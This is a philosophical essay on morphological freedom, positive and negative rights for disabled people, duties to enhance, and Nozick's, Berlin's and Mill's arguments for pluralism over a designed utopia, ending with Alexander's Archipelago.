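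On this view, a negative right favours people who are already able. Sandberg reports the charge that the top-functioning members of society tend to set the standard of ability, and that only altruism obliges them to protect anyone who falls below it. The deaf man keeps his right to refuse surgery, but hearing people design the offices, telephones and job interviews. In the interview *Human Enhancement Through the Ableism Lens*, Wolbring (2010) asked for "space and support" so that people can live with the abilities they have without being judged for it. He did not ask for a ban, which he thought untenable as long as people wanted the product.

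Sandberg replies that critics who accuse transhumanists of despising disabled bodies have overlooked the pluralism in morphological freedom. There are different kinds of strength, beauty and intelligence, so no body can be best in every respect, and the freedom to choose one's form does not lead everyone towards a single "supernormality". This is true of the idea, but Wolbring's prediction is about what employers, insurers and schools will reward. They could all reward the same few abilities while everyone remained legally free to choose.

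Sandberg's other reply is that Wolbring and Carrico are continuing the old debate between liberals and social democrats over how to allocate a society's resources, and do not really disagree with him about what morphological freedom is. He notes that they want a far stronger right than he does, since he argued only that changing one's body is permissible and deserves protection, while they want society to actively support it. He adds that richer societies can afford more positive rights and so turn luxuries into rights.

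This seems right about much of Wolbring's case, since two people can agree that nobody may force surgery on the deaf man and still disagree about whether taxes should pay for interpreters. It works less well against Carrico, whose question about valid consent arises within the negative right. Calling the dispute old also doesn't settle it, because the official still has to decide what to do about the interpreters.

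Wolbring also writes that no society can afford to enhance everyone who might wish it. If he is right, a general positive right to enhancement is unachievable, and he can more realistically demand support for people who remain unenhanced. Even the demand for that support could grow very large. The philosopher Joel Anderson, in *Disability, human rights to enablement, assistive technology, and enhancement*, notes that the United Nations convention on disability makes far-reaching claims about a human right to assistance in cases of impairment. If ordinary bodies came to count as impaired, billions more people might claim assistance under it.

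### Is there an obligation to enhance?

Some transhumanists would say the deaf man is making a moral mistake. In *A Transhumanist Fault Line Around Disability*, Bradshaw and ter Meulen (2010) compared the views of Sandberg and the transhumanist James Hughes on whether disabled people are obliged to enhance themselves. They found two ideas of freedom within the movement. In one, people are free when nobody interferes with the aims they already have. In the other, freedom depends on having the right aims, which reason can supposedly discover and which are much the same for everybody.

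Isaiah Berlin described the danger of each idea in his work on liberty. If freedom only means non-interference, society may abandon the people who cannot compete, and in Berlin's image the freedom of the wolves becomes the death of the sheep. If freedom means having the right aims, society may oppress people for their own good. Someone who is sure that hearing is better than deafness for everyone will see the deaf man's refusal as a mistake, and may come to think that forcing him to have surgery would set him free.

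Sandberg is wary of the second idea even in its most visionary form, which holds that humanity has a duty to move towards a posthuman condition. He finds versions of this view in the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. On this view, anyone who hesitates fails to contribute to the future of the species. Sandberg concludes that it cannot support an open-ended right to change or to refuse change, because making some changes would violate the duty, as would refusing others.

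The philosopher Julian Savulescu makes a more modest and more persuasive case, using two imagined couples. The first couple has a brilliant child who needs a cheap dietary supplement to stay that way. The parents don't bother to provide it, and the child's intellect sinks to average. Most people would say they did wrong. The second couple has an average child whom the same supplement would make brilliant, but they don't bother either. Both children end up with average intellects because their parents didn't make the same trivial effort. Savulescu argues that if the first couple acted wrongly, so did the second, and that the same should hold if the supplement were replaced by an equally safe and cheap biological intervention.

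The argument is hard to resist for anyone who thinks medicine matters because it makes lives go better. A critic could answer that losing a capacity is worse than never gaining it, but it isn't obvious why parents should care so much about the difference. In *Normal Human Variation*, Guy Kahane and Savulescu respond to Fukuyama's fear for equality. They argue that genetic and other biological differences already drive inequality, so enhancing people within the normal range may be necessary to achieve equality.

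Neither argument applies to the deaf man. Parents have duties to their children that adults do not have to themselves, and a child has not yet built a life that could be a reason to refuse. Even as a duty of parents, the idea is contested. Levin (2023), in *A world of difference*, sees disability advocacy as fundamentally opposed to any mandate that prospective parents use genetic means to maximise their children's capacities. Hall, in *Transhumanist Utopias*, goes further and argues that rejection of the disabled body partly motivates the quest for enhancement. The point about equality gives society a reason to offer enhancements to people who start with less, but it does not follow that they must accept them.

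A defender of the obligation could say that it is only moral and no law would enforce it. People have many duties, such as gratitude, that nobody may force them to perform. Sandberg's negative right would then survive. But people can be blamed for neglecting a moral duty, and Sandberg wanted to protect disabled people from public blame, among other things. If the deaf man had a duty to accept the cure, the official who called him irresponsible would be right.

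Bradshaw and ter Meulen doubt that anyone knows enough to announce such a duty. Humans can no more judge a posthuman life than a chimpanzee can know what it is like to be human. Much smaller differences cause the same problem. Sighted teachers, for example, lack a realistic understanding of what their partially sighted pupils experience. Evidence that a change is an enhancement would have to come from many people who chose it freely and were still glad of it years later. Coercion spoils this evidence, because if an official makes every deaf person have an operation, he cannot learn from the number of operations whether it was worth having.

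For the same reason, people need to be able to refuse a technology and to get rid of it. Wolf Schweitzer, an arm amputee who discussed the paper on his blog in 2014, pointed out that he can take off, repair or replace a prosthesis that fits over his stump. The alternative is a metal bolt anchored in the bone, which removes the need for a socket but leaves a permanent open wound around the bolt and makes the wearer depend on one surgical team. A health service that pays to install such devices but not to remove them helps people adopt the technology but not get rid of it.

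### Will falling prices solve the problem?

If enhancements become cheap enough, the argument over who pays for them will matter less. In 2001 Sandberg said economic experience suggested that prices would fall, and that people who fear a world of haves and have-nots wrongly assume the procedures will stay expensive. The cost of technology, he argued, generally falls exponentially relative to average wages, and new technology spreads faster and faster, both within western countries and from rich countries to poor ones. He thought it spread in much less time than a human generation, so even heritable changes would reach most people before the first altered children had grown up. He expected differences in values, and regulations that keep prices artificially high, to cause more inequality than the cost of the technology itself.

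Insulin is a hard test of this claim. Doctors in Toronto first gave it to a diabetic patient in 1922, and its discoverers sold the patent to their university for a token sum. Xinyang Hua and colleagues reported in 2016 that its average price in the United States nevertheless rose from $4.34 a millilitre in 2002 to $12.92 in 2013. Part of the increase came from newer versions replacing older ones. In 2021, a century after insulin's discovery, the World Health Organization estimated that about half of the people who needed it for type 2 diabetes were not getting it.

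Sandberg could, with some justification, blame patents and regulations that make it hard for new manufacturers to enter the market. But that would mean the spread of a medical technology depends on political decisions about markets as well as on engineering, so people can't simply wait for the price to fall. The big American price cuts of 2023 came after years of public anger and a new law limiting what older patients pay.

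Insulin is only one drug, so it cannot refute a claim about technology in general. A device made mostly of electronics may well get cheaper, as the telephone did. But an implant also needs a surgeon and years of follow-up, and those costs fall more slowly than the cost of a chip. Wheelchairs, hearing devices and artificial limbs are closer than insulin to what Sandberg had in mind. *How disability and assistive technologies knowledge might shape transhumanist orientations*, a Romanian pilot study from 2026, notes that economic, educational and social factors still keep these devices from being consistently available in many areas.

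### Freitas and the limits of a public health service

A public health service usually decides what to pay for by starting from the idea that it treats disease. In 1999 Robert Freitas, a theorist of medical nanotechnology, proposed a definition of disease that leaves much of the judgement to the patient. In Sandberg's summary of this "volitional normative" model, health is the optimal functioning of a biological system, judged by the patient's own genetic instructions rather than the population average. Disease is a failure to function either optimally or as the patient desires.

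The model only partly suits patients who want doctors to leave them alone. The deaf man doesn't want to hear, so he isn't ill under the half of the definition based on desires. But if he lost his hearing to meningitis as a baby, he is ill under the half based on genes, because his genes specify working ears. To protect him, the model would have to put his desires ahead of his genes whenever the two conflict.

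If desires do override genes, the model becomes very expensive. Before Todd Huffman got his magnet, he wanted a magnetic sense he did not have. By the test of desired functioning he was ill, and a service that promised to treat all disease would owe him the implant. Wolbring describes an "enhancement model of health" that would cost even more, because it treats every body as in ill health and in need of constant improvement, whatever its owner thinks. He imagines people buying private insurance for upgrades, until the state decides that some upgrade is good for society and covers it for everyone.

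Sweden had already faced a small version of the problem when Sandberg spoke. The government had stopped subsidizing the impotence drug Viagra and the slimming drug Xenical because it considered them "lifestyle medication". Patients could apply for an exception, but the Cabinet decided each case, and Swedish law made the details public. So politicians were judging individuals' medical needs, and patients had to give up their privacy to ask for help.

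Sandberg mentions two possible solutions but doesn't commit to either. A state could guarantee a baseline of health and leave everything else to the private sector, or it could give each citizen vouchers for a certain amount of care. Guaranteeing a baseline requires someone to define normal health, a judgement Freitas wanted to leave to the patient. Equal vouchers avoid that judgement, but they give someone who wants a magnet implant as much as someone whose kidneys have failed.

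Philosophers who have looked for a firmer line between treatment and enhancement have mostly not found one. Hofmann, in *Limits to human enhancement*, argues that appeals to nature and to disease both have shortcomings as ways of setting limits. He thinks enthusiasts have a similar problem, because they need a clear idea of what is good to explain why it is better to be stronger or live longer. Tabachnick, in *The Blurred Line Between Therapy and Enhancement*, adds that if the definition of health is flexible, so is the definition of disability. This matters to the deaf man because his access to interpreters depends on the state continuing to class him as disabled.

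It would probably be better not to use the same definition to decide both what a doctor may do and who pays. Freitas's model is a sensible guide to what a doctor may do for a willing patient, and it gives the doctor good reason not to press an unwilling one. Who pays should depend on how badly people need something and what else the money could buy. A service could then decline to buy Huffman his magnet without calling him healthy or ill, and keep paying for interpreters without first deciding whether deafness is a disease.

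### Hughes and enhancement as a public good

Hughes, a sociologist and one of the leading left-wing transhumanists, argues that markets alone will not spread the benefits of emerging technologies. In *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy*, a London conference address he published on 4 October, Hughes (2026) says that these technologies must answer to democratic control and that "their benefits must be universally shared as public goods". He argues that scientific knowledge comes from centuries of collective labour, so its benefits belong to nearly everyone and not to the few companies that now own the platforms, the robots and the AI. Without regulation and popular pressure, he expects innovation to concentrate power and deepen inequality. He proposes a four-tier programme that starts with public computing infrastructure and ends with individual self-determination.

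In an earlier paper, *Defining Disability in an Age of Enhancement*, Hughes (2010) considers what such a policy would mean for disabled people by comparing future enhancements to reading. He says illiteracy was normal for the species until the twentieth century, when it became a serious disability. Nobody now thinks that teaching people to read discriminates against those who can't, or that governments should concentrate on adapting workplaces for them. He concludes that public policy should get and keep as many people "literate, sensate and able-bodied as possible". Most people will come to see themselves as disabled if they lack access to new abilities that the affluent take for granted, whereas with access they can choose which abilities they want.

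The comparison with reading makes a good case for provision, but most states also compel children to learn to read. And as more people learned, employers and governments began to assume that everyone could read. Hughes does not want compulsion for adults. He says that enhancement enthusiasts can understand someone who prefers wheels to legs, or sign language to a cochlear implant, and that most disabled people see no conflict between seeking cures and supporting those who live without them. He also favours the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges a society by what its members are able to do and be. A deaf man with good interpreters can do a great deal, so on that approach paying for interpreters is as legitimate as paying for surgery.

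Democratic control does not guarantee the funding. Sandberg's distrust of central decisions applies to majorities as much as to officials. Most voters can hear, and once the operation was free to all, they might well ask why they should keep paying for interpreters. The deaf man would need a right to interpreters that did not depend on winning the vote.

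## Why prefer many ways of life to one designed utopia?

If the deaf man got everything he asked for, nobody could force the operation on him and the state would pay for his interpreters for life. Most other deaf people might still accept the cure, and he could end up with hardly anyone to sign with, even though nobody had infringed his rights. It takes many people to keep a way of life going, and a right over one's own body does not oblige any of them to help. Anyone who prefers a world of many ways of life to a designed utopia therefore needs arguments beyond that right.

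### People differ

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick lists Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, the Buddha, Frank Sinatra, the anarchist Emma Goldman and some thirty others, along with the reader and the reader's parents. He asks which society would be best for all of them, and whether it would have marriage, private property, and one religion or several. Nozick finds it incredible that there is "one best society for everyone to live in", and even more incredible that anybody now knows enough to describe it. He deliberately leaves out moral arguments for liberty, so a reader who rejects Sandberg's derivation of morphological freedom could still accept this argument.

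Nozick claims that good lives differ so much that no single kind of community is the best place for all of them. The list supports only the weaker claim that no single kind of life suits everyone. That could be true even if one large, tolerant city offered the best version of each life, with a monk and a boxer living two streets apart. Nozick also has a version of his claim for readers who doubt that each person has one best life. Perhaps many very different lives tie for best, and no single community is ideal for every selection people might make among them.

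The stronger claim is plausible because some ways of life depend on what the neighbours do. The deaf man might do best in a town where everyone signs, and a hearing musician probably would not. A tolerant city lets religious families keep the Sabbath at home, but it does not stop the traffic outside. The argument is weaker for Huffman's magnet, because he needs his neighbours only to leave him alone. Nozick concludes that "Utopia will consist of utopias", meaning many communities that pursue different ideals under a minimal set of common rules, which he calls the framework.

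### Goods that exclude one another

Nozick's argument from human differences allows that each person could have everything worth having in the right community. Isaiah Berlin denied even that. In an address printed in The New York Review of Books in 1988, he traced the dream of a perfect society to three assumptions: every genuine question has one true answer, there is a dependable way to find it, and all the true answers fit together. Reading Machiavelli made him doubt the third assumption. Machiavelli admired the pagan courage and strength that had made Rome powerful, and thought that people who lived by Christian humility could never sustain such a state. He did not condemn the Christian virtues, but he held that nobody could have both those and the pagan ones.

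Berlin came to believe that many good things conflict. Strict justice excludes mercy, and spontaneity excludes careful planning. He called a society that contained every good in full "conceptually incoherent", which is a stronger charge than calling it unachievable. He also denied that this was relativism, which treats values as tastes, like preferring coffee to champagne. He thought the competing values were objective, and that people could understand why someone would live by them even if they never would themselves.

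Technology could remove some of these conflicts. Someone who lived for a thousand years could spend a century in a monastery and then raise a family. But other conflicts do not come from a shortage of time. Sandberg observes that body modifications would lose most of their meaning for people if they were reversible. A person who could take a new shape every morning would have a freedom that Erik Sprague, the Lizardman, lacks, but could not also commit to one body for good, as Sprague has.

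A government could accept that justice and mercy conflict and still choose one mixture of them for everybody. Berlin (1958) would object. In *Positive versus Negative Liberty*, an extract from a lecture at Oxford, he argues that people value the freedom to choose so highly because they cannot have everything. If all their aims could be reconciled, choosing would lose its importance, and any loss of freedom that brought the final harmony nearer would seem justified. He blames the belief that such harmony is possible for much of the mass killing done in the name of historical ideals.

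This explains well why freedom matters, but it does not show that individuals should set the balance. That conclusion also requires the premise that no official has a better claim to know the right balance than the people who will live with it. Nozick supplies something close to this premise. He sees little reason to think that everyone would agree to one set of trade-offs, and he compares the preference for a single utopia to preferring a town with one restaurant and one item on the menu. He argues that a range of communities with slightly different trade-offs would let more people live close to the balance they want.

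Berlin thought that people must weigh liberty against equality, security and happiness. He pointed out that states limit liberty when they compel children to go to school and forbid public executions. His argument is therefore compatible with common rules about dangerous implants. It is also weaker against a modest planner who admits that his plan sacrifices some real goods and would not kill anyone for it.

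### Learning by trying

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill recommended variety as a way to find things out. He argued that people need to compare opposite opinions because they are fallible and most of their truths are half-truths. They should likewise try different "experiments of living" at their own risk, since practice will show what each is worth. He thought few people's experiments would improve on established habits if others copied them, but that without those few, human life would become a stagnant pool. Even people with no wish to experiment therefore gain by letting others do it.

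Mill put a time limit on this argument, calling diversity a good "until mankind are much more capable than at present" of recognising every side of the truth. If someone discovered the best way of life, the experiments would have served their purpose.

Mill also had a reason for letting people choose how to live that would hold even if a planner knew everybody's best life and made the experiments unnecessary. Judgement, self-control and moral preference grow only with use, and people use them when they choose. Someone who simply follows custom, even good custom, gets no practice, and a planner who chose people's lives for them would do them the same harm. Mill granted that a person who never chose might follow a good path and stay out of harm's way, but asked what his comparative worth as a human being would be. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and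 even say prayers, and thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange the men and women of his own day for them.

The philosopher of science Karl Popper, writing during the Second World War, applied the case for trial and error to governments. What he called a utopian engineer draws up a blueprint for the whole of society and works towards it. A piecemeal engineer may also have an ideal in mind, but attacks the most urgent evils one at a time, for example with a new system of health insurance. If the reform fails, the damage is limited and fairly easy to repair. If a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* compares the critical spirit he wanted in an open society to that of natural science.

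*The Politics of Democracy*, a 1951 review, quotes Popper's warning that a blueprint for all of society "demands a strong centralized rule of a few". He thought such rulers would be slow to learn of their mistakes because they have to discourage complaints to keep the plan going. His argument supports small, reversible reforms more than it supports many ways of life, since a government could limit itself to such reforms and still give everyone the same insurance, schools and rules about implants.

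Nozick connects learning with variety more directly. He assumes for the sake of argument that one kind of society is best for everyone and asks how anybody would find it. One method is design, in which people think hard about what the best society is and then model everything on their answer. He pictures cavemen planning the best possible society for all time, and asks whether our reasons for smiling at them also apply to us. The other method is a filter, which starts with many candidates and removes the bad ones. A filter usually needs less knowledge, since people can often recognise a defect even when they cannot describe the ideal.

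In Nozick's filter, people live in various communities and leave or change the ones they dislike. He insists that they actually try the communities, not just simulate them on a computer. Because people keep records, they can revive a kind of community they once rejected when conditions change, which biological evolution cannot easily do with a lost mutation.

Nozick applied this thinking to human bodies in a footnote. He complained that biologists tend to see genetic engineering as a design problem and worry about which types of person to produce. He suggested a "genetic supermarket" that would meet prospective parents' orders, within certain moral limits, so that no central decision would fix the future human type. If too many couples wanted boys, the government could require clinics to pair each of them with a couple who wanted a girl, and some couples would pay others to switch. His proposal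 concerns reproductive freedom, but the same reasoning applies to adults who alter themselves.

### How central mistakes spread

Sandberg warns that a government's bad decisions affect everyone, but he admits that individuals may err just as often. A simple calculation shows how much his warning proves.

Suppose that 1,000 people each choose a bodily change, and each choice has an independent 10% chance of doing harm. About 100 people will come to harm, and the number will fall between 80 and 120 roughly 97% of the time. Now suppose that one official chooses for all of them, also with a 10% chance of choosing badly. There is then a 90% chance that nobody comes to harm and a 10% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is again 100, and each person faces the same 10% risk, so someone who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer that people choose separately.

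Sandberg therefore needs a reason to think that 1,000 casualties are more than ten times as bad as 100. One reason is that a society recovers more easily when most of its people are unharmed. With 100 casualties, the other 900 people can nurse them and keep the hospitals running, but with 1,000, nobody is left to help. If the damage to society grows with the square of the number of casualties, for instance, the official's choice does about ten times as much damage on average as letting people choose separately.

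Learning can also strengthen Sandberg's case, but only if individuals learn faster than the official. Suppose people who chose badly see others doing better and switch after a year. Separate choice then causes about 100 person-years of harm. An official who corrects his mistake after a year causes no more harm on average. But he will probably be slower, because under a single rule nobody can compare themselves with neighbours who chose differently, and people may be afraid to complain. If he takes ten years, the average harm rises to 1,000 person-years.

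An official can also learn without giving people any choice about the final rule. He could try the change on 50 volunteers first, so that if it harmed everyone who had it, he would have harmed 50 people instead of 1,000. The value of learning therefore supports small trials, whoever runs them. Small trials matter more when the harm is permanent, because the people harmed can no longer switch. If people choose at different times, those who have not yet chosen can still learn from earlier choices, but once an official has applied an irreversible change to everyone, nobody can use the lesson.

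If the official is better informed than the public and errs only 2% of the time, he harms 20 people on average, a fifth as many as are harmed when people choose separately. Sandberg cannot reply that central errors spread, because the average already accounts for that. He can still appeal to the slow correction of central errors, as the table shows.

| Who decides | Chance of error | Average number who come to harm | Years until correction | Average person-years of harm |
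| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each person | 10% | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| One official | 10% | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| One official | 2% | 20 | 10 | 200 |

The official with a 2% error rate does less harm than letting people choose separately only if he corrects his mistakes within five years. If harm grows with the square of the number of casualties, separate choice does about half as much harm as the official, even when everyone corrects mistakes equally fast. But if harm is proportional to the number of casualties and the official corrects his mistakes reasonably quickly, he does less harm, and the argument about spreading errors gives no reason to stop him.

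Whatever single change he picks may be wrong for 15% of people because they have unusual bodies or aims. He then harms 150 people even when he chooses well, and the average number harmed rises to 167. Knowing more about the average person would not help him avoid this. He would have to assign different changes to different people. A planner who knew everyone well enough to do that, perhaps an AI, would no longer be imposing one way of life, but would still be deciding for them.

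Sandberg also argues that central policies tempt the people who write them to serve themselves, and that a single ethical policy makes many citizens act against their beliefs even if it physically harms nobody. But the calculation assumed that people who choose separately face independent risks. If all 1,000 freely bought the same faulty implant, they would all be harmed without any official being involved.

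### The unexplored options

Nozick's cavemen could at least have imagined people like themselves in their perfect society. In *Transhumanist Values*, which Sandberg quotes, Bostrom describes our present mode of being as a "minute subspace" of what the laws of physics permit. He supposes the rest may include "extremely valuable ways of living, relating, feeling, and thinking". People may not be able to recognise some of these values now, though they would want to want them if they knew them properly. Exploring this space requires people to change their bodies and minds, so Sandberg presents the idea as a right to explore.

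A space of possible ways of being this large presumably includes terrible ones, so its size is a reason for some people to explore it carefully, not for everyone to do so at once. Its size is a more direct reason not to design a utopia, because the designers would have to choose from the tiny part of the space that people know, and they could not tell what they were excluding.

Bostrom's argument does not fit easily with Berlin's. Berlin thought the values people can live by are many but finite, and must lie within a human horizon. He said he would not understand people who worshipped trees only because they were made of wood. Posthuman values might look just as senseless to us. Berlin's pluralism depends on people being able to understand ways of life that they reject, so a world that included posthumans might require people to tolerate ways of life they could not understand.

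### What if some futures are far better than others?

A world that kept its options open could still miss most of its opportunities. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, argues that humanity could survive and prosper yet fall far short of what it might have achieved. In an essay written with Fin Moorhouse, he describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that harms nobody else and can join many different groups and cultures. This is close to the future that More and Nozick hoped for.

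MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such a world could lose most of its potential value through a mistake its inhabitants never notice. They might own digital minds as people now own software, or ban the most valuable goods for seeming unnatural. On some views of population ethics, there might be too few of them, since many more happy people could have lived. Even variety could be a moral catastrophe if inequality is bad in itself, since some groups might keep short, natural lives while others had extraordinarily long, enhanced ones.

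The essay's explanation is that the value of a future may be a product of several factors rather than a sum, so a single bad factor ruins a future that does well on the rest. In a toy model with five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average value of a future is about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures score below 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. The essay counts a future as half as good as the best feasible one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of the best or extinction.

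Pluralism can waste most of the value that resources could produce. Imagine that 100 communities share the world's resources equally, and that one produces 100 units of value while each of the others produces one. Together they produce 199 units. If all of them lived like the best one, they would produce 10,000, so variety wastes 98% of the possible value. A pluralist may reply that nobody knows which community is the best, but this defends variety only if that ignorance is almost total. Imposing one community's way of life at random would also produce 199 units on average, so a planner who could pick the best community more than one time in a hundred would do better.

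Variety does much better if communities can learn from one another, because the other 99 could then copy the best one without being forced, though they might not want to. Nozick's filter removes only communities that their own members dislike, which is a serious gap in the case for leaving the outcome to people's choices. A community may please its members by mistreating animals or digital minds that cannot leave, and people who never come into existence cannot reject a community by moving out.

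Berlin would have rejected the calculation itself, because he thought that grading all values on one scale turned moral decisions into something a slide rule could perform. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider only moral views that can rank any two futures, which they admit is a very substantive assumption. If nobody can rank a world of monks against a world of long-lived posthumans, it makes no sense to say that keeping both wastes 98% of the value. But Berlin allowed no compromise over slavery or torture for pleasure, so incomparable values would not excuse a community that enslaved digital minds capable of suffering.

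The toy model also leaves out futures worse than nothing, which an imposed plan could produce. Someone who cares more about avoiding the worst outcome than reaching the best would be reluctant to stake everything on one guess. The small fractions don't imply contempt for ordinary happiness. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against thinking of a future worth a tiny fraction of the best as barren or hollow, since our own world without its harms might be worth only that much.

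MacAskill argues against imposing the best future now: "Committing today to some particular vision would be a great mistake." He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they are. Such a state would probably have very little risk of extinction, many flourishing moral outlooks, many futures still open and careful ways of making major decisions. He therefore agrees with Mill and Nozick about what to do first, but values variety chiefly because it may help people find something better.

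### A duty to become posthuman

Transhumanists who believe in a duty to approach posthumanity think they already know which direction is better. Sandberg also finds this idea in the work of the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov and the physicist Frank Tipler. Its supporters may believe that value increases in that direction, or that humanity has a collective purpose. Sandberg notes that their view requires a kind of value that is not just value for particular persons. The duty would apply even to a woman who is content as she is and has nothing to gain from changing.

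In Hohfeld's terms, someone with a duty to become posthuman has no liberty to stay unchanged. They could still have a claim against being changed by force, but that claim would be harder to defend if people who stayed human greatly reduced the value of the future.

Sandberg points out that under this duty, trying different forms would be useful only for finding the right ones, and a step in the wrong direction would be bad even if it made sense for the person who took it. Somebody would have to know which direction was right, and that is hard to claim if, as Bostrom believes, most ways of being are still unexplored.

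A transhumanist could avoid most of this conflict by giving the duty to humanity as a whole. A coastal town may need a lifeboat crew without every resident having to join. Similarly, humanity might have to ensure that some people become posthuman. If enough people volunteered, everyone else could stay human. The conflict would return if there were too few volunteers, or if the people who stayed human kept resources that posthumans could supposedly use much better.

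Sandberg also describes a more personal view, that changing oneself is a virtue and people ought to become more excellent versions of themselves. On this view, the choice of what to change must come from the person, and it would be bad to adopt an enhancement thoughtlessly to meet other people's demands. Someone could live up to this ideal by learning the violin and refusing every implant, so it is much less of a threat to the right to refuse.

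One can also find posthuman life attractive without believing that anyone has a duty to pursue it. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up*, argues that some posthuman modes of being would be very worthwhile and that becoming posthuman could be very good for human beings. Similarly, few would say that everyone must go to university, even though it can be very good for people.

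### Variety without freedom, and freedom without variety

People can value variety for itself, value it for what it brings, or object only to anyone imposing a way of life. These views lead to different responses if, for example, 950 out of 1,000 people freely choose the same memory implant. Someone who values variety for itself will regret this and may want to limit sales. Someone who values variety for what it brings will ask whether the other 50 people are enough to reveal the implant's drawbacks, and might pay them to stay as they are. Someone who objects only to imposition would object only to the limit on sales.

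Nozick belongs with the last of these people, at least on Bader's reading in *The framework for utopia*. Bader argues that diversity does not matter in itself for Nozick, whose framework allows it but does not require it. If everyone wanted the same kind of community, a uniform society would be better than a range of different ones. Mill also values variety as a means in his case for experiments in living, and his case for choosing one's own life would hold even if everyone chose the same one.

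A government could also impose variety by assigning newborn children to a hundred kinds of community and closing the borders between them. A researcher could learn a lot from the different ways of life in that world, but nobody in it would have chosen how to live.

Valuing variety for itself is the hardest of the three positions to defend. MacAskill and Moorhouse take it seriously, and say that if diversity matters morally, a future of nearly identical lives could lose almost all its value, even if each life were as good as possible. Many people would feel that something was missing from such a world. But if variety were always good, the end of foot-binding would be a loss in one respect, so the value of variety must depend at least partly on which ways of life it includes.

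A rule against imposing a way of life on others is itself an imposition, so it needs a defence too. Nozick called people who would force their ideal on others imperialists. Bader explains that the framework lets them live by their own principles but forbids them to conquer anyone, a restriction they never agreed to. Any common rules will displease some people, but Bader answers that everyone's wishes about their own community can in principle be met together, whereas an imperialist's wishes about other communities can all be met only if the people in them give up theirs. This will not persuade an imperialist to leave his neighbours alone if he believes they are wasting most of the future's value.

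## How could communities with incompatible ideals share one world?

The imperialist who thinks his neighbours are wasting the future is an extreme case, but even peaceful communities need some common rules if they share a planet. One community may pollute another's water, or someone who grew up in one may want to live in another. Nozick began by imagining a situation in which people would need almost no such rules.

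### Worlds that anyone may leave

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks the reader to imagine any world to live in, with any inhabitants. Everyone in that world can then stay or imagine a world of their own and move to it, and the people in those new worlds can do the same. Nozick calls a world an association if all its rational inhabitants are free to leave in this way, and an "east-berlin" if some are not. An association is stable if none of its members can imagine another that they would rather live in and believe would last.

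Someone might imagine a world in which he is king and everyone else serves him. His subjects would be better off in the same world without him, so they would leave together. Members of any association would likewise leave behind a group whose absence would benefit them. An association is therefore stable only if no set of its members could all do better by leaving together.

Nozick used similar reasoning to work out what each member could expect. For example, suppose the other members of Ann's community enjoy 100 units of benefit with her and 93 without her, before subtracting whatever they give her. They gain by keeping her as long as they give her less than 7 units. But they cannot give her much less than that. If they gave her only 5, a rival community that values her equally could offer 5.5, another could offer 6, and so on towards 7. The rivals cannot agree to keep their offers low,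 since Ann can always imagine another community.

Ann need not choose the community that makes her the largest offer. Nozick distinguishes what a member takes, which is what the others give up for her, from what she gets, which is how much membership is worth to her. She may greatly value her friends' company even if they give up nothing to provide it.

He did not prove that any stable association exists. Suppose a community's total benefit were the square of its membership, and the members shared it equally. In a community of ten, each person would get 10 units, and in a community of eleven, each would get 11. Everyone would keep leaving for a larger community, so no community would last.

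### What the model leaves out

The framework is Nozick's real-world version of this model, with communities in place of imagined worlds. People may join a community only if its members admit them. Nozick lists several ways reality falls short of the model. People cannot create neighbours at will, so the deaf man may not find enough people for a town where everyone signs. Communities affect one another, and somebody has to settle their disputes. Finding out about other communities takes effort, and moving to one costs money. Some communities will also try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

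These gaps weaken Ann's position. If she would lose 4 units by moving, an offer of nearly 7 elsewhere is worth less than 3 to her, so her present community can keep her by offering about 3. If she has never heard of the other communities, her own does not have to compete for her at all.

Real moving costs can be much higher. The Hutterites, a Christian group, hold their property in common, so someone who leaves a colony after forty years may have to start again with nothing. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the group's religious autonomy and refused a claim by two expelled members for a share of their colony's assets.

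Bader concludes that a community's stability is proof of its quality only if people could leave without coercion and without losing anything. Otherwise, members may stay in a community they dislike because they would lose too much by leaving. Nozick conceded that when people cannot meet all the conditions of the model, meeting more of them does not necessarily bring them closer to its benefits. Cheaper travel, for example, might help a talented few leave but strand the people who depended on them.

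The framework gives communities enormous latitude. Members may ban books, restrict sex or share all their income, and a commune may make anyone who wants to keep his own earnings leave. On the same principle, one island could forbid all implants and another require them. A person's freedom to modify his body, or to refuse, would then often depend on whether he could move elsewhere.

The rules may also change after people have joined. Nozick remarks that "don't join" is a more forceful reply to a complaint than "leave", because someone who has spent decades in a place has friends and roots there. His remedy is a contract in which newcomers can insist on compensation if the community later departs from its original terms, and they can use the money to move. This would protect someone who settled on an island years before it began to require a memory implant, but only if he had asked for such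 a contract when he joined.

### Alexander's Archipelago

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagined a similar world with a more detailed government in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He was responding to a weakness in ordinary liberalism, that people's choices change the surroundings in which others choose. While he was on a diet, his colleagues kept leaving open boxes of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge, and he knew he would take one. Being free to refuse did not solve the problem. But if governments act against every such indirect harm, powerful groups will soon ban whatever they dislike. Alexander's answer is to let people who want the same surroundings live together.

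In his story, a wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and offers a free ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Conservative Christians, radical capitalists and people who just want to lose weight each start their own. A central authority called UniGov stops communities from invading one another, using an army to which they all contribute. UniGov also deals with harm that crosses borders, and may use force if a community refuses to cut carbon emissions that threaten to ruin others. No community may broadcast to another that does not want to listen, so people who have given up television can keep it out.

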